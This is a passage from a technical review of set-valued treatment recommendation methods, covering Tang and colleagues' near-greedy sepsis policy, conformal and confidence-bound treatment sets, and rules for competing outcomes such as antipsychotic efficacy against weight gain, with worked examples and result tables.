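Tang and colleagues also tried a rule that measures losses from the best worst-case value in a state instead of from V\*. In the three-decision example, that value falls to 0.95 at the second decision, which lowers the cut-off there to 0.9025. The rule then allows the riskier treatment at the second decision, and it also does so at the first. Survival can then drop to 85.7 per cent, as it can with the simple list based on Q\*.

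### Cycles and convergence

Tang and colleagues prove that exactly one set-valued policy satisfies the near-greedy rule if the model has no negative rewards and no cycles, meaning that a patient can never return to an earlier state. The proof starts at the final states, where no decisions remain, and works backwards, so the sets for all later states are known before each new set is built. No set can be empty, because the worst-case value of the best action is at least ζ · r + (1 − ζ) · V\*, which meets the cut-off whenever r is zero or more.

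Under the same two conditions, the learning algorithm converges to this policy. The theorem also requires that rewards have finite variance, that the algorithm updates every state-action pair infinitely often, and that the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Hospital records contain a limited number of observations. If only a dozen patients received a treatment, replaying their records a million times brings the estimate closer to the average for those twelve, which may be far from the true value.

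Small errors in estimated values can also move the doctor's choice of treatments from one day's decision to another's. Suppose the second decision has an alternative with a 4 per cent risk and the third has one with a 5 per cent risk. If the algorithm estimates the value of the third-decision alternative at 0.951, the policy offers it and excludes the second-decision alternative, whose value falls to 0.96 × 0.951, or 0.913. If the estimate is 0.949, only 0.2 percentage points lower, the policy excludes the third-decision alternative and offers the second-decision one, which is then worth 0.96.

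Cycles cause a deeper problem, because the near-greedy rule may then have no solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the only action leads to the second state and gives no reward. In the second, action R ends the process with a reward of 1, and action L leads back to the first state with no reward. They set γ to 0.9 and ζ to 0.2, so the cut-off in the second state is 0.8.

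If the policy offers only R there, using L once adds two steps of delay, so L is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. That passes the test, so the policy should offer L as well. If the policy offers both, the worst case is a person who picks L every time and never reaches the end. L is then worth 0 and fails. An algorithm that follows the rule therefore adds L, removes it when its value falls, and adds it again when the value recovers. Offering R alone is a safe policy, but the near-greedy rule can't settle on it.

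In this example, the rule has no solution when the margin is at least 1 − γ². That threshold is 19 per cent when γ is 0.9 and about 2 per cent when γ is 0.99, as in the sepsis work. Tang and colleagues used a margin of 5 per cent for their main sepsis results. The sepsis model is far more complicated than this two-state example, so the rule may still have a solution there. But neither theorem applies, because patients in that model can return to earlier states and rewards can be negative.

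The sepsis estimates levelled off during training, but this doesn't prove much either. Tang and colleagues reduced the step size exponentially every 1,000 episodes to improve convergence. The sum of such step sizes is finite, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. Estimates will also stop moving once the steps become tiny, even if the rule has no solution.

They suggest removing cycles by adding time to the state, for instance by counting how often a patient has visited it. A patient on day three could then never return to a state from day one. This makes the model larger. If each of the 750 sepsis states had a separate version for each of 18 steps, there would be 13,500 states, and the estimates for all of them would have to come from the same patients' data.

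### Chains and grids

Tang and colleagues tested the near-greedy rule on small artificial problems, where they could calculate the right answer. Chain-5 has four successive decisions, each with four possible actions. Every action leads to the next state, and the actions differ only in small rewards between 0 and 0.05. Reaching the end earns a further reward of 1. CyclicChain-5 is similar, except that two of the four actions move back one state. The discount factor was 0.9 in both.

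In the comparison, the rule and the mixed-integer program were both given the model, because the program requires a known one. The comparison therefore tests the rule but not its ability to learn from samples. Each cell in the table gives the average number of actions offered per state. The figure in brackets is the worst-case value as a share of the optimum, in the state where that share is lowest.

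| Margin | Chain-5, near-greedy | Chain-5, program | CyclicChain-5, near-greedy | CyclicChain-5, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| 1% | 1.50 (99.0%) | 1.50 (99.0%) | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (100%) |
| 2% | 1.75 (98.1%) | 1.75 (98.0%) | 1.75 (98.1%) | 1.75 (98.9%) |
| 3% | 2.00 (97.1%) | 2.25 (97.0%) | 1.75 (97.9%) | 1.75 (98.9%) |
| 4% | 2.25 (96.2%) | 2.50 (96.1%) | 2.00 (96.8%) | 2.00 (96.8%) |
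| 5% | 2.75 (95.2%) | 2.75 (95.2%) | 2.00 (96.8%) | 2.00 (96.8%) |
| 10% | 4.00 (90.2%) | 4.00 (90.2%) | 2.00 (96.8%) | 2.00 (96.8%) |
| 20% | 4.00 (90.2%) | 4.00 (90.2%) | No convergence | 2.00 (96.8%) |

Whenever the near-greedy rule converged, it stayed within the margin and offered nearly as many actions as the exact method. On Chain-5 it offered fewer only at margins of 3 and 4 per cent, where the total across the four states was one action lower.

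Tang and colleagues write that on CyclicChain-5 the two methods consistently found the same largest policy. But at margins of 2 and 3 per cent, the policies were the same size and had different worst-case values, so they must have been different policies. The program's policies were safer because, unlike the near-greedy rule, it uses expected outcomes to choose between policies of equal size. The near-greedy policy also got worse between 2 and 3 per cent without offering any more actions. It must have swapped one option for another, so widening the margin can remove actions as well as add them.

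The failure at 20 per cent matches the two-state example. One step back on the chain adds about two steps of delay, which lowers the value by 19 per cent, so a 20 per cent margin allows it and a 10 per cent margin excludes it. Learning also failed to converge at all larger margins below 100 per cent. At 100 per cent the rule offers every action, and the worst-case value falls to 16.1 per cent of the optimum. Tang and colleagues then varied γ and ζ together on CyclicChain-5 and a 4-by-4 version of FrozenLake. The rule was stable when both were small and unstable when γ was large or ζ was close to 1.

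On Chain-5, the conservative rule's worst-case value stayed at 97.1 per cent for every margin from 5 to 20 per cent, so most of the permitted loss went unused. The reason is the rule's formula for permitted loss, which at a 5 per cent margin allows at most 0.0026 before the last decision. Rewards differ in steps of 0.01, so only actions tied with the best one qualify. At the last decision, the immediate reward is at least 1, and all four actions qualify.

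On the 8-by-8 version of FrozenLake, again with γ at 0.9, the conservative rule found no alternatives. At margins of 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the near-greedy algorithm offered an average of 1.25, 1.36 and 1.42 actions per state, with worst-case values of 99.1, 98.0 and 97.8 per cent of the optimum. The extra actions led to the goal by different routes of almost equal value. These results support the near-greedy rule for small margins and moderate discounting, in problems where the algorithm can try any action as often as it needs to.

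### Several strategies from one regression

Statisticians who study dynamic treatment regimes usually learn from records by regression, starting at the last decision. Yazzourh and Moodie (2026), in *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, adapted this procedure to yield several strategies instead of one. They argue that earlier methods do not suit retrospective data, and describe the algorithm of Tang and colleagues as an online method evaluated in a simulated intensive-care setting. This description is mistaken, because Tang and colleagues learned their sepsis policy from replayed hospital records. The regression approach still has the advantage that its model has no cycles, because a patient's recorded history only grows.

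Ordinary backward Q-learning first fits a regression that predicts the final outcome from the patient's history and last treatment. For each patient, it then takes the highest predicted value among the possible last treatments and adds the outcome observed at the previous decision. This sum, called a pseudo-outcome, becomes the target for a second regression, and the process repeats back to the first decision.

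Yazzourh and Moodie add one selection step, after the first regression. A last treatment qualifies if its predicted value is at least

max Q − ζ · |max Q|,

where max Q is the highest predicted value for that patient. (They write the margin as ε, although it is a fraction.) Suppose the margin is 10 per cent and the predictions for one patient's three possible last treatments are 20, 19 and 12. The first two qualify. For another patient, with predictions of 20, 15 and 12, only the first does. If no patient has more than two qualifying treatments, the method makes two columns of values. The first patient's row is 20 and 19. The second patient has nothing to put in the second column, so the method repeats the best value, and the row is 20 and 20.

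Each column then gets its own series of regressions back to the first decision. At every earlier decision, the regressions use the best treatment according to that column's values. This produces parallel value functions, each of which defines a complete strategy. The first column reproduces ordinary Q-learning.

Filling gaps with the best value makes the second strategy slightly favour earlier treatments that leave no choice later. In the second column, the patient with a near-equal alternative scores 19 and the patient without one scores 20, although both can expect 20 with the best treatment.

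The absolute value in the formula prevents the empty sets that a relative margin produces when values are negative. If the best treatment is worth −20 and the margin is 5 per cent, the cut-off is −21, so the best treatment stays in the set. But the permitted loss depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale. With the same margin and scores of +100 for survival and −100 for death, patients with a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of survival could lose up to 2 percentage points of that chance, while a patient with a 50 per cent chance could lose none.

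Yazzourh and Moodie describe the output as strategies whose expected value stays close to the optimum. If the estimates are exact and the values are not negative, this holds for a clinician who follows one strategy to the end, but not for one who switches strategies between visits, because the losses can then add up, as they do with a list based on Q\*. The method does not calculate the loss from the worst combination.

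It would not create any early choice in the three-decision example either. At the last decision both treatments qualify, with values of 1 and 0.95. The second column multiplies every earlier value by 0.95, which leaves the ranking of earlier treatments unchanged, so both strategies recommend the safest treatment at the first two decisions. The strategies can differ early on only if the value lost by choosing the alternative at the last decision varies enough between patients to change which earlier treatment looks best.

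Yazzourh and Moodie considered applying the selection at every decision but rejected it because the number of candidate strategies would grow exponentially. With 11 doses and six monthly decisions, for example, there are about 1.8 million possible dose sequences. But a guarantee does not require listing the sequences. The near-greedy rule carries back only the worst-case value of each state, and backward regression could do the same by using the lowest value in the offered set as the pseudo-outcome. The estimates would be noisy, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so the sets might be smaller than necessary.

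### Two simulations

Yazzourh and Moodie first simulated a single decision between two treatments. Each patient had ten characteristics, two of which determined which treatment was better. They fitted a linear regression and offered both treatments whenever the predicted difference between them was at most ε. Most of the patients for whom the regression picked the wrong treatment were offered both. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since a small estimation error can reverse the ranking only when the two predictions are close.

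This example uses an absolute margin, whereas they defined the permitted loss as a fraction of the best predicted value. Along the line where the two treatments are equally good, the expected outcome in the simulation runs from −0.5 to 2.5. A relative margin of 10 per cent would permit a loss of 0.25 at the upper end and none where the expected outcome is zero. An absolute margin of 0.1 permits the same loss everywhere, which is why the band in their figure is even.

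They also suggest ways to set the margin. One is to widen it until a chosen proportion of patients have more than one option. This would fix how many patients get a choice without considering how much worse the added treatments might be for them, and Yazzourh and Moodie say the margin should ideally reflect clinical considerations as well.

The second simulation covered six months of chemotherapy, with patients receiving one of 11 doses each month. Their chance of death rose with the size of the tumour and the toxicity from the drug. The reward for death was −60. The reward for toxicity was +5 if it fell by at least 0.5 and −5 otherwise. The reward for the tumour was +15 if it disappeared, +5 if it shrank by at least 0.5, and −5 otherwise. Yazzourh and Moodie learned strategies from 500 simulated patients who had received random doses, using margins of 10, 30, 50 and 90 per cent, and tested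 them on another 5,000.

All the learned strategies kept the sum of tumour size and toxicity lower than any constant dose did. The top-ranked strategy was the same as the one from ordinary Q-learning, as the construction guarantees. The others looked almost the same on the graph, even at the wider margins. Yazzourh and Moodie infer that many strategies have nearly the same value.

The strategies may also be similar because the method gives them little freedom to differ. It permits a loss only at the last decision and chooses the best treatment at all the others. A margin of 90 per cent should allow some very poor treatment. If the results barely change, the strategies are probably not using the loss that the margin permits, and the simulation shows little about what would happen if they did. The margin limits total reward, but the graph shows tumour size and toxicity instead, and it leaves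 out deaths.

The method added little computation, taking 2.1 seconds on a laptop compared with 0.29 for ordinary Q-learning. Yazzourh and Moodie acknowledge that two measurements per patient and a smooth, deterministic model of tumour growth make the problem much simpler than real care, and they leave tests on patient data to future work. They did not test free choice, though they could have done so in simulation by letting a simulated doctor pick any of the recommended doses each month, including the worst, and comparing the total reward with the margin.

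## Sets that express uncertainty or competing treatment goals

Statisticians have also built treatment sets using criteria other than a value margin. Some sets include every treatment that could still be the best, as in the earlier high-dose vasopressor example. Others include a treatment because it does better than its rivals on one outcome, such as symptoms, but worse on another, such as weight gain. In either kind of set, one treatment may be much worse for the patient than another.

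### Keeping every treatment that could be the best

In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) ran several learning algorithms on the same simulated patients and got conflicting recommendations for some patients. When two treatments work equally well, small estimation errors determine which one an algorithm recommends, and different algorithms make different errors. The researchers wanted a policy that reports such ties instead of breaking them arbitrarily. They consider one decision per patient, so losses cannot build up over a course of treatment as they can in sepsis care.

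Their greatest-lower-bound rule starts from a confidence interval for each treatment's average outcome among patients with the same recorded characteristics. The highest lower bound serves as a benchmark, and the rule offers every treatment whose upper bound reaches it:

C(x) = all treatments a with u(x, a) ≥ max ℓ(x, a′).

Here x stands for the patient's characteristics, ℓ and u are the lower and upper bounds, and the maximum runs over all treatments a′.

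Suppose the outcome is the chance of survival and the intervals are 0.74 to 0.86 for treatment A, 0.70 to 0.84 for B and 0.55 to 0.72 for C. The highest lower bound is A's 0.74. B's upper bound (0.84) exceeds it but C's (0.72) does not, so the rule offers A and B.

Now suppose that fewer patients in the records had received C, so its interval runs from 0.45 to 0.80. The rule now offers C as well, but only because greater uncertainty has raised its upper bound above 0.74. Its midpoint has fallen slightly, from 0.635 to 0.625.

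Uncertainty has the opposite effect in a non-inferiority trial. With a margin of 10 percentage points, only A would pass on these intervals. B would fail because its survival could be as low as 0.70 while A's could be as high as 0.86. The greatest-lower-bound rule offers two treatments on the first set of intervals and three on the second, while the non-inferiority test allows one on each.

### What coverage promises

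Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that the rule has a property called coverage. With an error rate α of 10 per cent, the offered set has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one optimal treatment.

The proof is short. Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in the direction that matters. If the benchmark bound is not too high and the best treatment's upper bound is not too low, then

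benchmark ≤ true value of the benchmark treatment ≤ true value of the best treatment ≤ upper bound of the best treatment.

The best treatment therefore reaches the benchmark and gets onto the list. The rule can leave it out only if one of the two bounds is wrong, which has a chance of at most 5 + 5, or 10 per cent.

The benchmark is the treatment with the highest lower bound, so it is more likely than the others to have a bound that is too high by chance. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues note that researchers may need to choose it using a separate part of the data. The guarantee also depends on valid intervals for each kind of patient, and they acknowledge that few methods produce them.

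Coverage does not limit how bad the other treatments on the list may be. A list of every available treatment has perfect coverage but gives no guidance. In the example with the wide interval, C may save as few as 45 per cent of patients when A saves as many as 86 per cent, and the guarantee still holds for a list that contains both. Coverage also does not indicate which treatment on the list is optimal.

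A coverage guarantee can be conditional or marginal. Conditional coverage holds for every kind of patient, and the greatest-lower-bound rule provides it if its intervals are valid. Marginal coverage holds only on average across patients, so a method could reach 90 per cent overall with coverage of 95 per cent among nine-tenths of patients and 45 per cent among the rest.

### Conformal sets

Because valid intervals are hard to come by, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also adapted conformal prediction, a general technique for turning single predictions into sets with a chosen error rate. In their simulations it worked as follows:

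1. On 40 per cent of the records, train any ordinary policy-learning algorithm. It names one presumed best treatment for each patient.
2. On another 40 per cent, fit a model that predicts the outcome of every treatment. A treatment's score is the highest prediction among the other treatments minus its own prediction, so a low score is good.
3. On the remaining 20 per cent, compute the score of each patient's presumed best treatment, and find the cut-off that 90 per cent of these scores do not exceed.
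4. For a new patient, offer every treatment whose score is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the model predicts survival of 0.80 with A, 0.77 with B and 0.635 with C. The scores are −0.03, 0.03 and 0.165. With a cut-off of 0.05, the method offers A and B.

A positive cut-off works exactly like an absolute margin on the predicted outcomes, here 5 points for every patient. Unlike in a margin-based set, the 5 points come from how far the algorithm in step 1 and the model in step 2 disagree about which treatment is best, and no clinician has judged that loss acceptable. The method also doesn't respond to limited evidence about a particular treatment. If C's interval widens and its prediction drops to 0.625, C stays off the list, although the greatest-lower-bound rule would add it.

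The cut-off can also be negative if the algorithm and the model agree closely. With a cut-off of −0.04, even the best treatment is listed only if it beats the next best by 4 points, and the patient in the example would get an empty list. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues suggest reading an empty list as if it included every treatment.

Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage because researchers can check the calibration records against the right answers. Medical records don't show which treatment was best, because a patient receives one treatment and nobody observes what the others would have done. The labels from step 1 are therefore guesses. If they match the model's predictions better than the true best treatments would, the cut-off will be too low and the sets will be too small.

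As a remedy, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues replace a fraction r of the labels with treatments drawn at random. Random treatments tend to have worse scores, so the cut-off rises and the sets grow. They prove that marginal coverage holds once r is large enough, provided that random labels tend to score worse than both the algorithm's labels and the true ones. But the required r depends on the unknown best treatments, so nobody can calculate it. They concede that the method has no formal guarantee for any fixed r.

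### Simulated patients

In the main simulation, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues used 10,000 patients for training and 5,000 for testing, with four possible treatments. Treatments 1 and 2 were tied for best in nearly two-thirds of patients, and treatment 3 was best in the rest. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew every patient's true best treatments. The error rate was 10 per cent throughout.

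The table shows some of their results. A causal forest estimates treatment effects by averaging many decision trees. The last column gives the average outcome if someone picks at random from the list. The simulation's formula implies a maximum of about 2.36.

| Method | Average number offered | At least one best treatment offered | All best treatments offered | Outcome of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
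| Causal forest, single treatment | 1.00 | 96% | 35% | 2.29 |
| Conformal set from that policy, r = 0 | 1.49 | 97% | 82% | 2.28 |
| Conformal set from that policy, r = 0.1 | 1.63 | 98% | 93% | 2.28 |
| Greatest lower bound, linear model | 1.62 | 97% | 92% | 2.27 |
| Greatest lower bound, regression forest | 2.64 | 100% | 100% | 1.51 |
| Weak linear policy, single treatment | 1.00 | 35% | 35% | 1.08 |
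| Conformal set from the weak policy | 3.45 | 100% | 100% | 1.24 |

The good set-valued policies identified most of the ties between treatments, which a single recommendation cannot show, with almost no loss in outcome. Coverage alone can be of little use. The regression forest's lists always contained a best treatment, but its intervals were so wide that the lists also contained many poor ones, and picking from them at random lost about a third of the attainable benefit.

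Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues count the last row as a success because the conformal set improved on the weak policy. It did so by offering an average of 3.45 of the four treatments, which barely narrows the clinician's choice.

A second simulation had four groups of patients with different best treatments, a pattern that the linear model probably could not represent. With that model, the greatest-lower-bound rule still offered 97 per cent of patients at least one best treatment. A random pick from its lists averaged 1.91, compared with 2.52 for the causal forest's single recommendation. Among patients for whom treatment 3 alone was best, the rule listed only that treatment in 6 per cent of cases.

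### Deferral, trauma care and fertility treatment

Earlier research on learning to defer studied algorithms that make some decisions and pass the rest to a human expert. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues point out that such an algorithm is a set-valued policy that offers one treatment when it decides and every treatment when it defers. A more general set-valued policy can also defer part of a decision. For the patient with the narrow intervals, it can rule out C and let the doctor choose between A and B.

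The approaches coincide when there are only two treatments, as in their study of trauma care, where the choice was whether to give a massive transfusion. They used 32,480 accident records with 31 characteristics each, and the outcome was survival to 24 hours and 28 days. They compared two versions of the greatest-lower-bound rule with conformal sets at four values of r. The estimated survival rates were all similar and close to the rate that the clinicians had achieved. They selected the greatest-lower-bound rule with a linear model, which made a firm recommendation for 85 per cent of the 6,679 test patients and deferred for the rest. The estimates give little reason to expect that following this rule would have saved more lives.

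The in-vitro fertilisation experiment used 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation from several clinics. The treatments were six dose levels of gonadotropin, a hormone that makes the ovaries produce more follicles, and the outcome was the number of follicles. Conformal sets were built with r at 0, 0.3 and 0.6. As r fell, the high doses dropped out of the sets while the middle doses stayed, and most patients still had more than one option.

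Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues see this order of exclusion as a clinical insight that single-treatment policies miss, and note that it fits recent evidence favouring lower doses. But lowering r only lowers the cut-off, so each patient's doses drop out in order of predicted yield, worst first. A table of the predictions would show the same order and the size of the differences.

High levels of the hormone estradiol increase the risk of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, a complication of the treatment. When the researchers always picked the lowest dose on the list, estimated estradiol was lower than with a random pick, and the yield fell only slightly. The algorithm had not used estradiol to build the lists, but a clinician who knows about the risk can consider it when choosing a dose, provided that the list includes a low one.

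### When two outcomes conflict

Another approach is to use the second outcome when constructing the set. In *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012) object to combining outcomes into one score, because someone must then decide, for example, that one unit of effectiveness is worth three units of side effects. Even if the designers could agree on this trade-off, not all future patients would share it.

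They ask clinicians an easier question, which is how large a difference in each outcome would need to be to justify changing treatment if everything else stayed the same. With two treatments, their rule offers only one if it is better by at least that amount on one outcome and not worse by that amount on the other. Otherwise it offers both.

Suppose clinicians set the thresholds at 5 points on a symptom scale and 3 kilograms of weight. With invented figures for two drugs, the rule gives these lists:

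| Symptom relief with drug A, compared with B | Weight gain with drug A, compared with B | Offered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points better | 1 kg more | A |
| 8 points better | 4 kg more | A and B |
| 2 points better | 1 kg more | A and B |

The lists in the second and third rows look the same, even though the drugs differ in ways that matter to the patient in the second row and hardly differ in the third. The rule also applies the thresholds to estimated differences without allowing for error, so a list may contain both drugs only because a small study gave a poor estimate of one of the differences.

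Laber and colleagues tested the set-valued rule on simulated patients who gave different weights to the two outcomes. They compared it with policies that maximise a fixed combination of the outcomes, and measured how much worse each policy did than the best treatment for the patient's own weights. For the set-valued rule, they imagined one clinician who picks the better treatment for the patient 75 per cent of the time and another who always picks the worse one.

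When the outcomes conflicted in only 10 per cent of patients, the fixed combinations did well unless the weights were badly wrong. When they conflicted in 45 or 80 per cent, even slightly wrong weights could produce losses almost as large as those of the clinician who always picks the worse treatment. The 75 per cent clinician's losses stayed fairly stable across all three cases and all patient preferences.

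That stability depends on the assumption that clinicians choose well 75 per cent of the time. In the case with the most conflict, the rule offered both treatments to 90 per cent of the patients, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the clinician's choice. The sets helped most when conflict was rare. In that case, 80 per cent of patients had a single recommended treatment, and a clinician who always picked the worse option from the list still did better than one who chose well 75 per cent of the time without a list.

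With two decisions, the value of the first treatment depends on which treatment the clinician will later pick from the second list. Laber and colleagues consider every rule for choosing from that list, work out the first-stage recommendation under each rule, and offer every treatment recommended under at least one. This is far more lenient than requiring a worst-case guarantee.

### Preferences that change during treatment

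Patients also learn what matters to them as treatment goes on. A patient who gains a lot of weight on a first drug may care more about weight when choosing the second. *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) extends the earlier method to any number of treatments and decisions, and allows preferences to change between decisions.

Ranking treatments by a fixed weighting of outcomes can eliminate moderate treatments. Suppose four treatments have expected scores on two outcomes of (1, 9), (9, 1), (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6). With equal weights, their averages are 5, 5, 4.9 and 4.6, and no other weighting puts the third treatment first. Even a rule that offers every treatment that ranks first under some weighting would therefore offer only the two extremes, although many patients might prefer the compromise.

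The usual alternative is Pareto dominance, which excludes a treatment only if another is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. Under this rule, the third treatment stays, but the fourth is excluded because the third scores higher on both outcomes, (4.9, 4.9) against (4.6, 4.6). However, the difference of 0.3 may be too small to matter, and the fourth treatment may be cheaper, or the patient may be allergic to the third.

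Lizotte and Laber therefore tried using thresholds, as in the earlier work. One treatment "practically dominates" another if the other is not better by more than the threshold on any outcome and is worse by more than the threshold on at least one. Under this rule, adding a treatment can shorten the list offered. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three treatments score (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6) on two outcomes. The first dominates the second, and the second dominates the third, but the first does not dominate the third, which is better by 0.7 on the second outcome. If only the first and third treatments are available, the rule offers both. If the second is also available, the rule offers only the first.

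Lizotte and Laber consider this unacceptable and use a stricter test, which excludes a treatment only if another is at least as good on every outcome and better by more than the threshold on at least one. This test keeps all three treatments. It also keeps treatments that are slightly better on one outcome and far worse on another, so they suggest showing those with a warning.

For earlier decisions, the algorithm calculates each treatment's expected outcomes under many possible plans for later treatment. A lenient version offers a treatment if it is undominated under at least one later plan. A cautious version offers it only if it is undominated under every later plan, and so may offer no treatment at all. The number of plans is a serious obstacle. One part of the medical example had more than 10¹²⁴ later plans consistent with the treatment lists for later decisions. Keeping only the plans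 that the regression model could have produced for some single reward reduced this to 1,213.

### The schizophrenia trial

The medical example used data from 1,460 patients in CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Most patients started on one of five drugs chosen at random. Those who stopped because the drug did not work or had unacceptable side effects could switch to another drug in a second phase. Lizotte and Laber scored the severity of psychotic symptoms and body mass index at the end of the study, including the latter because weight gain is a common side effect. They converted both to percentiles, with higher scores for milder symptoms and lower weight, and set the thresholds at 2.5 points.

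They compared four rules for the choice of the first drug:

| Rule | Average number offered, out of 5 | Patient states with at least one drug excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Best for some fixed weighting of the outcomes | 2.26 | 100% |
| Pareto dominance, lenient version | 4.14 | 68% |
| Strict threshold test, lenient version, without drugs that carry a warning | 4.30 | 55% |
| Strict threshold test, cautious version | 2.56 | 100% |

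Under the fixed weighting, most lists contained only olanzapine, which did better on symptoms, and ziprasidone, which did better on weight. Together, these two eliminated the more moderate drugs, as the extreme treatments do in the four-treatment example.

Lizotte and Laber argue that designers should prefer whichever of two acceptable rules offers more choice. But a list of more than four drugs out of five hardly narrows the decision. The cautious rule narrows it more, and they call its recommendations "extremely 'safe'" as long as the patient's later drugs also come from the lists. Safety here means only that no alternative is clearly better overall, so a drug can qualify with excellent results on weight and poor results on symptoms. The lists also ignore uncertainty in the estimated outcomes, which Lizotte and Laber left for later work.

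### Near-optimal treatments for a single outcome

In *Near-optimal Individualized Treatment Recommendations*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider a single decision with one outcome. Their sets contain only treatments whose expected outcome is close to the best. They assume that lower outcomes are better and offer every treatment whose expected outcome is at most c times the lowest.

In one of their simulations, the expected outcomes of three treatments depend on two patient characteristics, X₁ and X₂, each between 0 and 1. For a patient with both at 0.6, the expected outcomes are 3.16, 3.00 and 4.20. With c at 1.2, the limit is 3.60, so the rule offers the first two treatments. For a patient with both at 0, the outcomes are 1, 3 and 3, and the rule offers only the first treatment.

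Meng and colleagues want doctors to choose c according to what they regard as indistinguishable. They also suggest a doctor could try two or three values of c and show the patient the shortest list first. They argue that withholding equally good options may be legally and morally wrong.

Like the relative margin in the sepsis work, the ratio fails when values are negative. To handle outcomes like a change in blood pressure, Meng and colleagues suggest taking the exponential first, which turns a difference of b into a ratio of exp(b). The conversion is exact only if outcomes vary among patients in the same way under every treatment. The exponential gives extra weight to high values, so a treatment with more variable results would look worse than its average.

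The simplest way to find the sets is to predict every treatment's outcome and compare the ratios with c, but this depends on accurate predictions. Meng and colleagues propose two alternatives based on outcome weighted learning, which treats the problem as classification. They represent the treatments as corners of a regular shape, such as a triangle for three treatments, and the algorithm gives each patient a direction from the centre. The penalty for pointing towards the treatment a patient received is proportional to how bad the outcome was, divided by the probability of receiving that treatment. Minimising the total penalty turns the direction away from treatments with bad outcomes.

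Their two-step method estimates the ratios between expected outcomes from the slope of the penalty, then compares them with c. The one-step method builds c into the penalty itself. Each treatment has an alignment with the patient's direction, and the alignments always add up to zero. As a treatment's alignment increases, its penalty rises by c per unit above zero and by 1 per unit just below zero. Let μ₁ be the expected outcome of the best treatment and μⱼ that of another. Starting from zero, raising the best treatment's alignment slightly adds c · μ₁ per unit to the total penalty, and lowering the other's by the same amount subtracts μⱼ per unit. This exchange reduces the total only if μⱼ is greater than c · μ₁. The algorithm therefore gives a negative alignment only to treatments outside the permitted ratio, and offers all the rest.

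In an example that Meng and colleagues plotted, the two-step method offered two or three treatments much more often than the true rule would, and the one-step method came closer to the true rule. Both methods use finite data, and in practice the researchers adjust the zero threshold slightly to improve the results.

That adjustment requires a score that can compare sets of different sizes. The score is the sum of the offered treatments' expected outcomes divided by 1 + (n − 1) · c, where n is the number of treatments offered. With two treatments, the pair scores at least as well as the better treatment alone exactly when (μ₁ + μ₂) / (1 + c) ≥ μ₁, which simplifies to the original rule, μ₂ ≥ c · μ₁. With three or more treatments, the best-scoring set can differ slightly from the set the rule defines.

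Meng and colleagues applied the approach to data from patients with type 2 diabetes who took injectable drugs. They transformed the data to suit the ratio rule and used the scoring formula to choose between their two classification methods.

### Reading a list of two treatments

Suppose a doctor is given a list of two treatments, A and B, and A has the better estimate or is the usual choice. The rule used to make the list determines what the doctor can conclude about B.

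| Why B is on the list | What the doctor can conclude | What should guide the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimated outcome is within a clinical margin of the best | B costs the patient little, if the estimates are right | Cost, convenience, side effects |
| Its upper confidence bound reaches the highest lower bound | B may be the best treatment or a much worse one | Further evidence about B or about this patient |
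| Its score is below a conformal cut-off | The model predicts a similar outcome, within a distance that no clinician chose | The size of the predicted difference |
| Neither treatment is clearly better on both outcomes | B may be better on one outcome and worse on the other, or much the same on both | The patient's priorities, once the doctor knows which case applies |

Mistaking one kind of list for another can do serious harm. Suppose the hospital has run out of B, and the screen shows A and C for the patient whose interval for C ran from 0.45 to 0.80. A doctor used to margin-based lists would regard the two as nearly equivalent and might choose C because it is easier to give. If the true chances of survival are 80 per cent with A and 45 per cent with C, choosing C would lead to 35 more deaths per hundred such patients. The software would still have worked as intended, and the list would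 have met its coverage guarantee.

Misreading a list of competing treatments causes a different kind of harm. A list may include two antipsychotics only because the better choice depends on whether the patient minds gaining weight. A doctor who assumes the drugs are interchangeable may pick one without asking the patient.

The algorithms already calculate most of what a doctor would need to tell these cases apart. Laber and colleagues point out that their rule provides the estimated average of each outcome along with the list, and Lizotte and Laber propose showing the expected results on each outcome's own scale. For the greatest-lower-bound rule, the screen could show the intervals. A doctor who sees "74 to 86 per cent" beside A and "45 to 80 per cent" beside C is unlikely to think the two treatments are equally good.

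## The sepsis experiment and the limits of hospital records

Tang and colleagues tested their near-greedy algorithm on the intensive-care records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, 2,883 of whom died in hospital. The records covered the period from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after. The team used the four-hour steps, 750 states, 25 dose combinations and ±100 rewards described earlier. They trained on 70 per cent of the patients, validated on 10 per cent and tested on 20 per cent. They mainly wanted to see whether the algorithm could find reasonable near-equivalent treatments, rather than to find the best policy for sepsis.

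### Which doses shared a list

With a margin of 5 per cent, the policy offered more than one action in half of the states. To see which treatments tended to appear together, Tang and colleagues counted how often every other action was offered alongside each top-ranked one. Michael Sjoding, a co-author and critical care physician who often treats sepsis, helped interpret the counts.

Fluids without a vasopressor were by far the most common actions, and the lists often put neighbouring volumes together, such as under 500 mL with 500 mL to 1 L. The differences between these volumes are not trivial, and the team thought that grouping them made sense for some patients but not for all. Clinical trials give the grouping some support. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that neither generous nor restrictive use of fluid in early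 treatment has proved better in recent trials. But similar overall results for two strategies do not mean that both suit the same patient.

Among actions that combined a little fluid with a vasopressor, those with similar vasopressor doses tended to appear in the same list, which is also what a doctor would expect.

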